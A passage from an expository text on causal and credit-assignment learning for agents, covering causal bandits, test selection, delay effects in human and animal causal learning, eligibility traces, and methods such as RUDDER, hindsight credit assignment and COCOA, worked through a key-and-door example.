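For 64 variables, this gives 63 experiments when k is 1, 19 when k is 8, and 7 when k has no limit.

These bounds assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no selection in the sample. They also leave out statistical error and the cost of randomising many variables at once, as Eberhardt and colleagues note. An agent that only needs to know which variables its actions can affect has to learn far less than the whole graph. It can randomise all its actions together, as Interventional Boundary Discovery does.

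*Hierarchical Causal Bandit* (2021) reports a result by Eberhardt that, in the worst case, the expected number of experiments grows in proportion to the number of variables even if the agent picks single variables at random. Typical cases can be easier. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) considers random graphs with d variables, where the agent intervenes on a random selection of them. When connections are dense, the expected share of connections whose direction the agent fails to recover shrinks in proportion to 1/d. When connections are sparse, this share is not guaranteed to shrink, but it varies less from one large graph to another.

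This result allows hidden confounders, but it requires a form of faithfulness, the assumption that intervening on a variable noticeably changes the distribution of everything it influences. The lamp with the on-off button would violate this assumption, because pressing the button at random leaves the lamp lit half the time, as before.

### Learning against earning reward

When an agent experiments, it also gives up rewards it could have earned by doing something else. Researchers study this trade-off with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. In a causal bandit, the actions are interventions on variables in a causal graph, and the agent sees the other variables as well as the reward.

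Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid (2016), in *Causal Bandits*, give the example of a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, moisture and a soil nutrient. Each season she can control at most one of them. Under their algorithm, she only observes for the first half of the T seasons. If the factors vary independently, the average yield in naturally warm seasons equals the average yield she would get by heating the field, so she can learn the effect of heating without doing it. In the second half, she tests the settings that rarely occur naturally.

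Lattimore and colleagues measure success by simple regret, which is how much lower the expected reward of the agent's final choice is than that of the best action. With N two-valued factors, their method's simple regret after T trials is roughly proportional to √(m/T), compared with √(N/T) at best for methods that ignore the graph. Here m is the smallest whole number τ, starting from 2, for which at most τ factors have a value that occurs less than 1/τ of the time. With 50 factors that each take both values equally often, m is 2 and the regret is about a fifth as large as for methods that ignore the graph, ignoring constants and logarithms.

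The saving depends on knowing the graph. If warm seasons are also dry, their yield reflects both conditions, and observation alone would mislead the farmer about the effect of heating. Lattimore and colleagues have another algorithm for such cases, but it requires knowing how each intervention changes the direct causes of the reward.

Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2025) prove in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* that when the graph is unknown, finding the direct causes of the reward first and then concentrating on them can be the wrong approach. Suppose an agent can set two of ten switches each round. Each switch stays off unless the agent turns it on, but turning on the first two together also turns on the other eight. Only this action earns a reward, but because it turns on every switch, the agent cannot learn from it which switches the reward depends on. To find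 out, the agent must try other pairs, which earn nothing.

In such cases, an agent that reduces its probability of a mistake about the causes to about e^(−T) over T rounds loses reward in proportion to T. Shahverdikondori and colleagues' method skips the search for causes, and in their experiments it reduced the total reward lost by up to a factor of 20 compared with earlier methods. They expect less conflict between learning the causes and earning reward if the other switches sometimes change by themselves, since the agent could then learn about those switches while earning the reward. Their proof also assumes a fixed environment with no hidden variables. If the first two switches might one day stop operating the others, knowing which switches matter would be worth losing some reward.

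### Random, greedy or planned tests

Random tests are the simplest to run and need no list of hypotheses, so they can reveal effects that nobody thought of. At first they are nearly as informative as chosen tests. In the detector task, putting each object on the machine with probability 1/2 gives an average of 0.84 bits on the first test, compared with 1.00 for the best choice. The difference grows as the agent rules out hypotheses. By the fourth test of the greedy sequence above, half of all possible object combinations would reveal nothing. Random tests therefore suit a simulator or other setting where trials are quick, harmless and easy to undo.

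Greedy tests are a better choice when each trial takes noticeable time or money and the agent has a reasonable list of hypotheses. The agent should then compare how much information each test gives per minute or per dollar. A test that gives 0.9 bits in a minute gives information 54 times as fast as one that gives 1 bit in an hour. A test is also worth running only if its result could change what the agent does. At the clinic, an agent that can't see patients' ages would choose treatment 0 whether or not the two treatments cure the same people, so it has no reason to test whether they do.

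A greedy agent can overlook an action that prepares for a useful test. Fetching a thermometer has an information gain of 0 because it reveals nothing about whether a switch controls a heater, but the next test may require the thermometer. A planning agent compares whole sequences of actions and can find such steps, but the amount of computation grows quickly. With four objects, there are 16 possible combinations per test and 65,536 sequences of four tests, even before allowing for choices that depend on earlier results.

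Planning is most valuable when a test is irreversible, because the test may rule out later ones. A chemist with one sample should weigh and photograph it before dissolving it, even if dissolving it would reveal the most. Risk needs a separate limit, since a test with high information gain might still break the robot. The agent can first exclude actions that could cause unacceptable damage, then begin with small, reversible changes.

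When a small change has no visible effect, *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (Su, 2026) suggests strengthening one factor of the action or observing for longer and over a wider area. Observing more widely is usually safer. Changing only one factor at a time can miss effects that require a combination of factors, as the single-object tests did, so some tests should change several factors together. A factorial design does this systematically.

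## Why learners credit recent and nearby causes

An agent that has run a test must decide how long to wait for the result. If a fan starts as soon as the agent presses a switch, the switch is the likely cause. If the fan starts an hour later, the agent has done hundreds of other things in between, and any of them could have started it. Most learners handle this with a proximity prior. They expect causes to be close to their effects in time or space, so they give recent and nearby events most of the credit.

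The philosopher David Hume named three cues to causality, which Greville and Buehner (2012) list in *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* as precedence (the cause comes first), contingency (the effect follows it regularly) and contiguity (the two are close together in time and space). Contiguity is the least dependable of the three, since seeds take weeks to sprout and a thermostat can control a boiler two floors below. A prior that favors recent and nearby causes therefore helps learners where most effects are quick and local, but misleads them elsewhere.

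### What a longer window costs

Suppose an agent has 20 kinds of action and looks back ten steps from an outcome. It has 200 candidate causes, one for each kind of action at each delay. If it looks back 1,000 steps, it has 20,000 candidates. To keep the same overall risk of a false alarm, it must lower the p-value threshold for each candidate from 0.00025 to 0.0000025.

If the agent chose its actions at random and the effect is equally strong at every delay, it needs only about 50% more data to detect the effect as reliably among 20,000 candidate causes as among 200. Computation is a bigger obstacle, especially when an effect requires two actions together, because 200 candidates form about 20,000 pairs and 20,000 form about 200 million.

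Looking further back causes much more trouble for a learner that credits whatever came before an outcome. Suppose an irrelevant action occurs at random about once every ten seconds. It will occur in the second before 10% of outcomes, in the ten seconds before 63%, and in the minute before more than 99%. If a real cause acts within a second and precedes every outcome, a learner can easily pick it out with a one-second window, but with a one-minute window it looks almost the same as the irrelevant action.

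A window that is too short causes a different error. Suppose a person presses a key in 40 of 100 short intervals, and 30 of those presses light a lamp that never lights otherwise. ΔP is 30/40 − 0/60 = 0.75. Now suppose the lamp lights a few intervals late, always in an interval without a press. Someone who looks for the effect only in the same interval gets 0/40 − 30/60 = −0.5, as if pressing the key kept the lamp off. Buehner and May (2009), in *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams*, call this an attribution shift, in which the late effect counts against the real cause and in favour of an unseen one.

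### The discount factor and the eligibility trace

Reinforcement learning usually expresses the proximity prior with two numbers between 0 and 1. The discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of later rewards in the return:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The second number, λ, determines how far back each correction reaches. In temporal difference (TD) learning, the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the return it expects from each state s. After every step it calculates the TD error, which measures how much better or worse things went than it had predicted:

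δ_t = R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)

To decide which estimates to correct, the agent keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of the states it has visited. At each step it:

1. multiplies every state's trace by γλ, then adds 1 to the trace of the current state;
2. calculates δ_t;
3. changes each state's estimate by α × δ_t × its trace, where α is the learning rate.

A state visited k steps ago therefore receives (γλ)^k of the full correction. The same method works for estimates of action values. The table uses two common settings, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

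| Steps back | Discount alone, γ^k | Trace, (γλ)^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.002 |

The trace halves about every 11 steps, mostly because of λ. The agent can still learn about distant rewards when the trace is small, because it can also pass credit back through its estimates. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay by a researcher who favours TD learning, explains that repeated corrections carry value back to earlier states. With λ = 0, the reward at the end of a 100-step corridor affects the estimate for the last step on the first run, the one before it on the second run, and the first step only on the hundredth. Increasing λ speeds this up. Practice does not change the effect of the discount, so a reward 100 steps away never counts for more than 0.37 of its size.

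Passing credit back through states works only if the states in between contain some information about what the agent did. Suppose an agent posts a letter, wanders about for 100 steps and then receives a reply. If nothing it observes in between depends on whether it posted the letter, those observations cannot pass the credit back. The trace must then span all 100 steps, by which point its weight has fallen to 0.002. This problem is the main reason for methods that skip over long gaps.

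### Preferring early rewards and learning from them

A discount can express a preference, such as valuing money today over the same amount next year. An engineer may also discount rewards to make learning easier. If every reward includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the plain sum of 1,000 rewards has a standard deviation of about 32. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces this to about 7, so the agent needs less data to compare actions.

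The disadvantage of discounting is that the agent learns to maximise discounted rather than undiscounted return. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 2 that arrives 100 steps later than a reward of 1 is worth only 0.73 by comparison, so the agent will take the smaller reward, which is a mistake if its owner doesn't mind waiting. An engineer who discounts only to reduce noise should therefore judge the trained agent by its undiscounted return.

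Greville and Buehner tested whether people who discount delayed rewards more steeply are also more affected by delay when they judge causes. In their first experiment, 91 students rated how well pressing a button lit a triangle after 0, 2 or 5 seconds. They also chose between smaller sums of imaginary money now and £200 or £10,000 after delays of up to 20 years. People who discounted one sum steeply tended to discount the other steeply too (a correlation of 0.54), and those whose ratings were most affected by delay at one level of contingency tended to be most affected at the other (0.55). The correlation between the two tasks was −0.11, indistinguishable from 0. A second experiment also found no link.

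The data from 89 people make a positive correlation much above 0.1 unlikely. However, the tasks differed in more than their purpose, since one involved seconds and the other years. An animal study that Greville and Buehner review provides similar evidence. As the delay grew, rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, became better than undamaged rats at learning what their actions did, but they were also more likely to choose a small immediate reward over a larger delayed one.

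### Delays of a few seconds

The best-known evidence that delay interferes with human causal learning comes from the delay experiment mentioned in the first section, which had a ΔP of 0.75 (Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson, 1989). People pressed a key that lit a triangle. When the triangle lit two seconds after the press, they could tell the key from one that did nothing, but they couldn't when the delay was four seconds or more.

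The limit depends on what people are asked to do. In *Instrumental judgment and performance under variations in action-outcome contingency and contiguity*, Shanks and Dickinson (1991) repeated the task with 24 people. As a control, they replayed each person's flashes regardless of what the person pressed. Twelve people rated the key, and their ratings still differed between the real condition and the replay at a delay of four seconds. The other twelve played for points, gaining 3 for each flash and losing 1 for each press. A press earned an average of 3 × 0.75 − 1 = 1.25 points whatever the delay, but this group pressed reliably more in the real condition than in the replay only when the flash was immediate.

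The difficulty arose partly because people kept pressing during the delay. In the four-second condition, flashes came an average of 2.3 seconds after the raters' most recent press, which often had not caused the flash. Buehner and May (2003), in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, criticise such procedures because delay also weakens the evidence that participants see.

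In their own experiments, the effect of a delay depended on how long people expected the cause to take. When participants knew a delay was possible, gaps of up to four seconds no longer impaired their learning. Computers usually respond at once, so people in the earlier studies may have been looking only for immediate effects. Shanks and Dickinson object that the players had no reason to care when a flash came, yet still failed to press for delayed ones. But players who expected an immediate flash could have failed to notice that pressing was worthwhile.

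In their 2009 experiments, Buehner and May showed people a tank driving over sensor disks, with explosions following immediately or after two or five seconds. They told participants that unseen aircraft might also be bombing the tank, although the disks caused every explosion. Delays generally made people credit the disks less and other causes more. Showing people beforehand that the background produced no explosions by itself helped. Longer exposure to the delayed explosions did not, as one would expect if people link events only within a time window shorter than the delay. If each delayed pairing added just a little less evidence than an immediate one, more pairings should have made up for it.

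A brief signal between an action and its delayed outcome can also help people connect the two. Alcalá, Kirkden and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, had 81 students fire at invading mushrooms and rate how far their shots caused the explosions. Ratings averaged 66 out of 100 with a two-second delay and 45 with a six-second delay. A half-second flash soon after the shot raised the six-second rating to 57. In a second experiment, a flash near the start of the gap raised the rating from 31 to 48, while one near the end raised it only to 37. The flash made no difference at two seconds, when people could already make the connection.

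### False credit from chance closeness

In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. Most of the birds developed a habit, such as turning in circles or swinging their heads from side to side. Skinner proposed that a bird happened to be making some movement when food arrived and then repeated it, which made it more likely to be making the same movement when food arrived again. He compared this to superstition.

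John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded what the birds did throughout each interval. Most birds pecked shortly before food was due and did other things earlier in the interval. Accidental pairings should have given different birds different habits, so Staddon and Simmelhag attributed the behaviour mainly to the birds' expectation of food.

An algorithm that strengthens every action taken shortly before a reward can become superstitious in Skinner's sense, repeating actions that have no effect on the reward. Temporal-difference (TD) learning partly prevents this. If food arrives every 15 steps and the agent's state includes a clock, the agent learns to predict the food, so the TD error falls to 0 and no action gets further credit. But an agent that already turns in circles all the time still has no record of what happens when it doesn't. It needs to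 skip the turn at random moments to measure the second term of ΔP, the probability of food without the turn.

Closeness in time can also shift credit from one real cause to another. In a 1987 experiment that Buehner and May describe, people alternated between two keys, each with a ΔP of 0.5. One key produced a flash immediately and the other after four seconds. People rated the slow key far too low and the fast key too high. Buehner and May suspect that the slow key's flashes raised the fast key's rating because they arrived while people were using the fast key. This is a plausible guess, since the original report gave only averages.

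### Looking back from the reward

TD learning has also been the leading theory of how animals learn about rewards, because bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, closely resemble TD errors. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and co-workers proposed a different account, called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR). In this model, an animal learns mainly when a reward arrives, by looking back at what preceded it. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a prediction, as Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, explain:

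P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If a tone precedes every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, P(cue | reward) is 1, the ratio of rewards to tones is 0.1, and the predicted probability of a reward after a tone is their product, 0.1.

The model implies that the amount an animal learns from each reward should be proportional to the time between rewards. The animal can update P(cue | reward) only when a reward arrives, but it updates the ratio continuously. Both terms must cover the same stretch of the past, or the prediction will mix old and new conditions. If the animal bases both on roughly the last hour, each reward should count for about 1/60 of the estimate of P(cue | reward) when rewards come every minute, and about 1/6 when they come every ten minutes.

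Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found this pattern in mice. A quarter-second tone came just over a second before a drop of sugar water, and once the mice had learned to expect the drop, they licked before it arrived. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Gap between trials | Trials needed to learn | Total of the gaps |
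|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The total barely changes from 30 to 600 seconds, so the mice learned about as well with nine out of ten trials removed. The rule fails at an hour, where it predicts 1.3 trials.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, one minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as mice given 50, even when the six-trial mice spent the rest of the hour in the apparatus. Extra tones did not slow learning. The most informative test gave sugar after only half the tones, which doubled the time between rewards without changing the time between tones. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn. The rule predicts 44 if the time between rewards matters and 91 if the time between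 tones does.

That result also conflicts with an older idea, described in *Information, certainty, and learning*, that learning speed depends on the ratio of the time between rewards to the length of the cue. Learning a 10-second cue with rewards 100 seconds apart should then take as many trials as learning a 100-second cue with rewards 1,000 seconds apart. According to Burke and colleagues, theories of this kind predict that learning takes no fewer rewards when half the tones go unrewarded.

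The scaling rule is better established than the mechanism. When Burke and colleagues scaled a TD model's learning rate by hand, the model fitted the behaviour nearly as well as ANCCR, although it did not reproduce the final dopamine responses. They object that TD learning does not explain the scaling, whereas ANCCR predicts it. The mice did nothing to earn the sugar, and the gap between tone and sugar never changed, so the study shows how much an animal learns from each reward but not how far back it can assign credit to its own actions.

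The main experimental reply from the prediction-error side appeared before this study, so it does not address the scaling. In Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, mice learned that an odour led to water 75% of the time. Extra water without warning made them lick less to the odour, but the same extra water after a second odour did not. The first odour's ΔP was 0.25 in both cases, and its retrospective contingency was also the same, so neither measure explains the difference. TD learning can explain it if the model includes the waiting time between trials. Unsignalled water makes waiting more valuable, so the first odour brings a smaller improvement. Waiting gains less value when a second odour comes before the extra water.

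Jeong and colleagues answer that mice may treat two odours that both precede water as partly the same cue, which would protect the first odour's link with water. This is an extra assumption, but they also report evidence that is harder to explain with rival models. Mice learned that two tones led to sugar, and then for five days the first tone led to nothing. On later days, they heard only the second tone, still followed by sugar. When the first tone brought sugar again, they relearned the link slowly. Mice that had not received sugar without the first tone relearned it within a few trials. Sugar without the first tone, rather than the first tone without sugar, seems to have weakened the memory.

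Other observations challenge both ANCCR and standard TD models. *The Transmitter*'s essay notes that dopamine briefly rises when a virtual-reality display suddenly moves a mouse closer to a reward, as a TD error should, but simulations of ANCCR do not reproduce this. Burke and colleagues found that dopamine began to respond to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials but began to dip at missing rewards only after about 107, whereas standard TD models predict that the two develop together. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that dopamine also seems to drive responses such as licking directly. This complicates tests of both models because it makes licking an imperfect measure of what a mouse has learned.

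### Closeness in space

The strongest form of spatial closeness is contact. A learner that considers only objects within a robot arm's reach has fewer possible effects to check and misses little. But the same rule would miss effects produced through a remote control, a magnet or a message sent over a network. For such actions, the relevant distance is the number of links between the agent and the object. For example, a switch wired directly to a lamp is one link away from it, even if the lamp is in another building.

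### Setting the delay scale

The simplest way to set the trace is to choose the number of steps, h, after which it should fall to half, and make γλ equal to 0.5^(1/h). For h = 100, this gives 0.993. If γ is 0.99, the discount alone halves the weight every 69 steps, so the engineer has to raise γ before any value of λ can achieve this.

These weights decay with each step, however long the step lasts. If a robot's controller goes from 10 decisions a second to 100 with the same settings, a trace that halved in 1.1 seconds now halves in 0.11. Replacing both γ and λ with their tenth roots restores the old time scale; a γ of 0.99, for example, becomes about 0.999.

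Where the agent can randomise its actions, it should measure the delay with the lag-by-lag comparison described earlier, then choose an h at least as long as the longest delay that matters. If it has no estimate of the delay, it can run several traces at once, with half-lives of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and keep the one that best predicts new data. When an effect arrives 300 steps after an action, the action still has a weight of 0.81 in the longest trace, 0.13 in the middle one and almost none in the shortest. With three traces, the agent can cover this range roughly without testing each of 1,000 delays separately.

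The pace of events can also guide how far back a learner looks for causes. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* that an animal that forgets too quickly cannot find distant causes, while one that remembers for too long wastes effort and links unrelated events. They conclude that memory should be short when events come quickly and long when they are rare. Their model predicts that dopamine will climb steadily towards a reward only when the memory trace is short compared with the trial. In mice that heard a tone of changing pitch before each reward, dopamine climbed this way when the gaps between trials averaged 8 seconds, but not when they averaged 55. This supports the model but does not measure memory directly. An artificial agent with nothing better to go on could reasonably use the pace of events to set its initial memory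 length, though some effects can be slow even in a busy environment.

Sometimes it is easier to change the task than the learner. A device can send a confirmation as soon as it receives a command, like the early flash in the mushroom game. The agent can also wait before acting again, as Greville and Buehner's participants tended to do when delays were longer. If effects arrive within 20 seconds, an agent that acts every 30 seconds has only one of its own actions to credit for each outcome. But it gets fewer trials per hour, so waiting suits slow equipment better than a fast simulator.

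## Tracing a late reward to the actions that earned it

An eligibility trace gives an action less credit the longer ago it happened, whether or not it mattered. Since 2018, researchers have developed several methods that instead estimate how much each earlier action contributed to a reward. A small task with three rooms shows how they differ. In the first room, an agent can pick up a key, which earns no immediate reward. In the second, it collects ten apples, each of which earns a reward. In the third, it can open a door for a reward of 1, but only if it has the key.

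*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses two versions of this task, adapted from Hung and co-authors (2019). In the low-variance version, every apple is worth 1. In the high-variance version, the apples in one episode (a single run through the rooms) are either all worth 1 or all worth 10.

The calculations below use the high-variance version with some simplifying assumptions. The agent takes the key half the time, low-reward and high-reward apples are equally likely, and the agent always collects all ten apples and opens the door if it can. The return is therefore 10 or 100 from the apples, plus 1 if the agent took the key.

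### Crediting every action with the whole return

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters, θ, in the direction that increases the expected return, J. The simplest of them, REINFORCE (Williams, 1992), estimates this direction from complete episodes:

∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π(A_t | S_t) · G ]

Here ∇ log π(A_t | S_t) is the change in parameters that makes action A_t more likely, and G is the return of the whole episode. An episode with a return of 101 therefore strongly reinforces every action in it, including those that did not affect the return.

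Suppose θ is a single number that sets the probability p of taking the key, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then ∇ log π is 1 − p = 0.5 when the agent takes the key and −p = −0.5 when it leaves the key. The estimate is 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 or 0.5 × 101 = 50.5 with the key, and −5 or −50 without it. The average of the four is 0.25, which is correct because raising θ increases p at a rate of p(1 − p) = 0.25 and each extra key is worth 1.

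The apples cancel out because their value doesn't depend on the key, and because the changes for all the possible actions average to zero:

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

For the same reason, an action that affects nothing receives zero credit on average, but a great deal in any one episode. The estimates for the key have a standard deviation of about 36, over 140 times the true value, so the agent needs about 20,000 episodes before the standard error of the average falls to 0.25.

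The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, the return V(S_t) the agent expected before it acted. This leaves the average unchanged. In the example, V is 55.5 and the standard deviation falls to 22.5, so the agent still needs 8,100 episodes. The baseline can't remove the randomness in the apples' value, because the agent doesn't know that value when it chooses.

Mesnard and colleagues found the same pattern. An actor-critic agent, which uses a policy gradient with a learned baseline, solved the low-variance version perfectly but needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door in the high-variance version.

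An engineer could add a reward for picking up the key, an example of reward shaping. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) warns that too much shaping can divert an agent from its task. If the agent could drop the key, for instance, it might earn more reward by picking it up repeatedly than by opening the door.

### Paying out the return early

Return decomposition avoids this problem by moving rewards to earlier steps without changing their total. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, do this in four steps:

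1. They treat the whole return as one reward at the end of the episode.
2. They train a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, to predict that return at every step from what has happened so far.
3. They give each step a new reward equal to the change in the prediction, g_t − g_{t−1}.
4. They add any remaining prediction error at the end, so that the new rewards have the same total as the old ones.

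In the example, an accurate network predicts 55.5 before the agent reaches the key, 56 once the agent takes it and 55 if the agent leaves it. Taking the key therefore gives an immediate reward of 0.5, and leaving it gives −0.5. If the predictions are exact, later rewards average zero whatever the agent did, so the update for the key can ignore them. The estimate is then 0.25 in every episode, so it has no noise.

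Chance differences in the apples' value affect the credit at another step, where the agent collects the first apple. The prediction rises by 45 if that apple is worth 10 and falls by 45 if it is worth 1. Collecting the apple receives this change as credit or blame, although it earned only the apple's own value. RUDDER thus credits or blames an action for information that happens to arrive at the same time. Opening the door receives no credit because the prediction already included the effect of an agent with the key opening it.

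If the network's prediction changes for no good reason, whatever the agent was doing at the time gets false credit. The opposite error, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away, occurs when later observations contain the same information as the important action. If the screen always shows whether the agent has the key, the network can base its prediction on the screen in the last room instead of on the pick-up, and the credit comes much too late. They solve this by giving the network the differences between consecutive steps, so the key appears in its input only when the agent picks it up.

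A test of RUDDER used a grid task in which only the first two of 20 moves matter. The best pair of moves gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately. RUDDER learned much faster than temporal-difference learning and reward shaping, which both have to pass the late reward back through 18 irrelevant moves.

The evidence from 52 Atari games is weaker. Adding RUDDER to PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method) raised final scores in 29 games and lowered them in 23, a split that chance could easily produce. RUDDER improved scores considerably in four games that the researchers chose for their delayed rewards. It processed these games in chunks of 500 frames, and the researchers acknowledge that the network has trouble with very long sequences.

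### How much more likely the action looks in hindsight

RUDDER predicts forwards from each action. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reverse the question and ask how likely the action was, given what happened later. They compare this probability, h, with the policy's original probability of taking the action:

h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

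Here y is a state that the agent later reached. The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to reaching y. The method weights each later reward by this ratio:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σ_k γ^k · (h(a | s, S_k) / π(a | s)) · R_k ]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and R_k is the reward k steps later. An agent that has opened the door must have taken the key, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it. If the states in the apple room don't show whether the agent has the key, the ratio there is 1 for both choices and the apples cancel. The agent can also learn about the choice it didn't make, because each episode gives a ratio for every possible action.

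A classifier estimates h by learning to predict the agent's action from the state in which it acted and a later state, much like the multistep inverse models described earlier. The classifier must be accurate, and its input must include everything that influenced the action. Suppose a lamp in the first room signals valuable apples, and the agent usually takes the key when the lamp is on. If the classifier's input leaves out the lamp, it will estimate that the agent is more likely to have taken the key when the apples are valuable, and taking the key will get credit for the apples.

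The method also fails in a much more ordinary situation, when the screen shows the key while the agent collects apples. Every state in the apple room then reveals the earlier choice. The ratio for taking the key is therefore 2 in all of these states, so the key receives credit for all the apples. The four estimates become 5.5, 50.5, −5 and −50, the same as in REINFORCE.

Another version from Harutyunyan and colleagues conditions on the return instead of a later state, and multiplies the return by 1 − π(a | s)/h(a | s, G). This requires every action to remain possible whatever the return, but in the example a return of 101 is possible only if the agent took the key. The estimates therefore average 0.125, half the correct value, even with more data.

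### Why the choice of outcome decides the variance

In *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), Meulemans, Schug and colleagues attribute the usual failure of hindsight credit assignment to defining the outcome as a state. A detailed state usually contains evidence of the agent's earlier actions, so almost all of them seem necessary for reaching exactly that state. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, state-based hindsight credit is identical to REINFORCE. Camera images and continuous measurements come close to meeting this condition.

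Their method, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), measures an action's contribution to a rewarding outcome, u:

w(s, a, u) = P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

Meulemans and colleagues' method weights each later reward by w, a measure of how much an action contributed to an outcome. The outcome can be the size of the reward or the object that produced it. The estimates remain unbiased as long as the outcome contains all the available information about the reward and the contributions are exact. In a simplified setting, they prove that leaving out any detail beyond that information never increases the variance, so the reward itself is the best choice of outcome.

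Suppose the outcome is the object, either an apple or the door. An apple is equally likely with or without the key, so its w is 0 and apples add nothing to the estimate. For the door, w is 1 for taking the key and −1 for leaving it. The estimate is 0.5 in episodes where the agent takes the key and 0 in the others, so its standard deviation is 0.25 instead of 36.

If the outcome is the size of the reward, apples worth 1 can't be distinguished from the door, which also earns 1. An agent with the key receives an average of 6 rewards of this size, compared with 5 for an agent without it and 5.5 overall. So w is 6/5.5 − 1, or about 0.09, and each apple worth 1 gives the key a little undeserved credit. The estimates still average 0.25, and their standard deviation is slightly lower, at 0.23, so low variance doesn't guarantee that the credit goes to the right action. Meulemans and colleagues recommend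 using the object as the outcome when different objects give equal rewards.

In the COCOA paper's own key-and-door task, COCOA kept performing well as the distance between the key and the door grew, while state-based hindsight credit and the other methods got worse. COCOA still depends on a learned model of contributions, and it gives an action full credit for any reward that arrives on the same step.

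### A baseline that accounts for luck

Mesnard and colleagues keep the policy gradient but improve its baseline with information from later in the episode:

∇J = E[ Σ_t γ^t ∇ log π(A_t | S_t) · (G_t − V(S_t, Φ_t)) ]

G_t is the return from step t onwards, and Φ_t summarises what happened later. In the example, Φ_t could be the value of the apples. The baseline is then 10.5 for low-value apples and 100.5 for high-value ones, and the estimate is 0.25 in every episode.

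Φ_t must contain no information about the action beyond what the state already gives. If it included whether the door opened, the baseline would equal the return, and the agent would conclude that its choice didn't matter. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness. To prevent it, they train one network to guess the action from Φ_t and another to produce a Φ_t that makes the guess no better than one based on the state alone.

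The table gives the estimate for the key in each kind of episode, assuming that every learned quantity is exact.

| Method | Key, cheap apples | Key, valuable apples | No key, cheap apples | No key, valuable apples | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole return | 5.5 | 50.5 | −5 | −50 | 0.25 | 36 |
| Return minus its average | −22.25 | 22.75 | 22.75 | −22.25 | 0.25 | 22.5 |
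| Hindsight, state shows the key | 5.5 | 50.5 | −5 | −50 | 0.25 | 36 |
| Hindsight, using the return | 2.75 | 25.25 | −2.5 | −25 | 0.125 | 18 |
| COCOA, size of reward | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| COCOA, object | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| RUDDER | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Baseline that knows the apples' value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In practice, neural networks only approximate the quantities these methods need. In the high-variance task, Mesnard and colleagues' method learned to open the door quickly and reliably, and it beat both versions of hindsight credit. In the low-variance task, where ordinary actor-critic learning was enough, the two hindsight methods had trouble even collecting the apples. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that classifier errors caused this. Their own method has a similar weakness. In a simpler task with almost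 no luck, it did slightly worse than the plain policy gradient because some information about the action leaked into Φ_t.

### Linking moments through memory

Temporal value transport, by Hung and co-authors, is one of two related methods that look for links between distant moments in an agent's memory. The agent can retrieve records of earlier steps. If it strongly recalls the key when it reaches the door, the method adds the value expected at the door to the reward for the step with the key. This assumes that the agent recalls a moment because it mattered. If the agent recalls the first room to check the colour of the walls, the method also credits whatever it was doing there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also point out that the added value can change which policy is best.

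Synthetic returns, which Raposo and co-authors introduced in 2021, use regression. A network learns to predict each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier states, and the agent receives each state's contribution as an extra reward when it visits that state. This can credit a state directly for a much later reward, but regression finds associations, which may not be causal. If the agent nearly always pulls a useless lever just before it takes the key that earns the reward, the regression can't separate the lever's effect from the key's.

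### Asking a language model for an explanation

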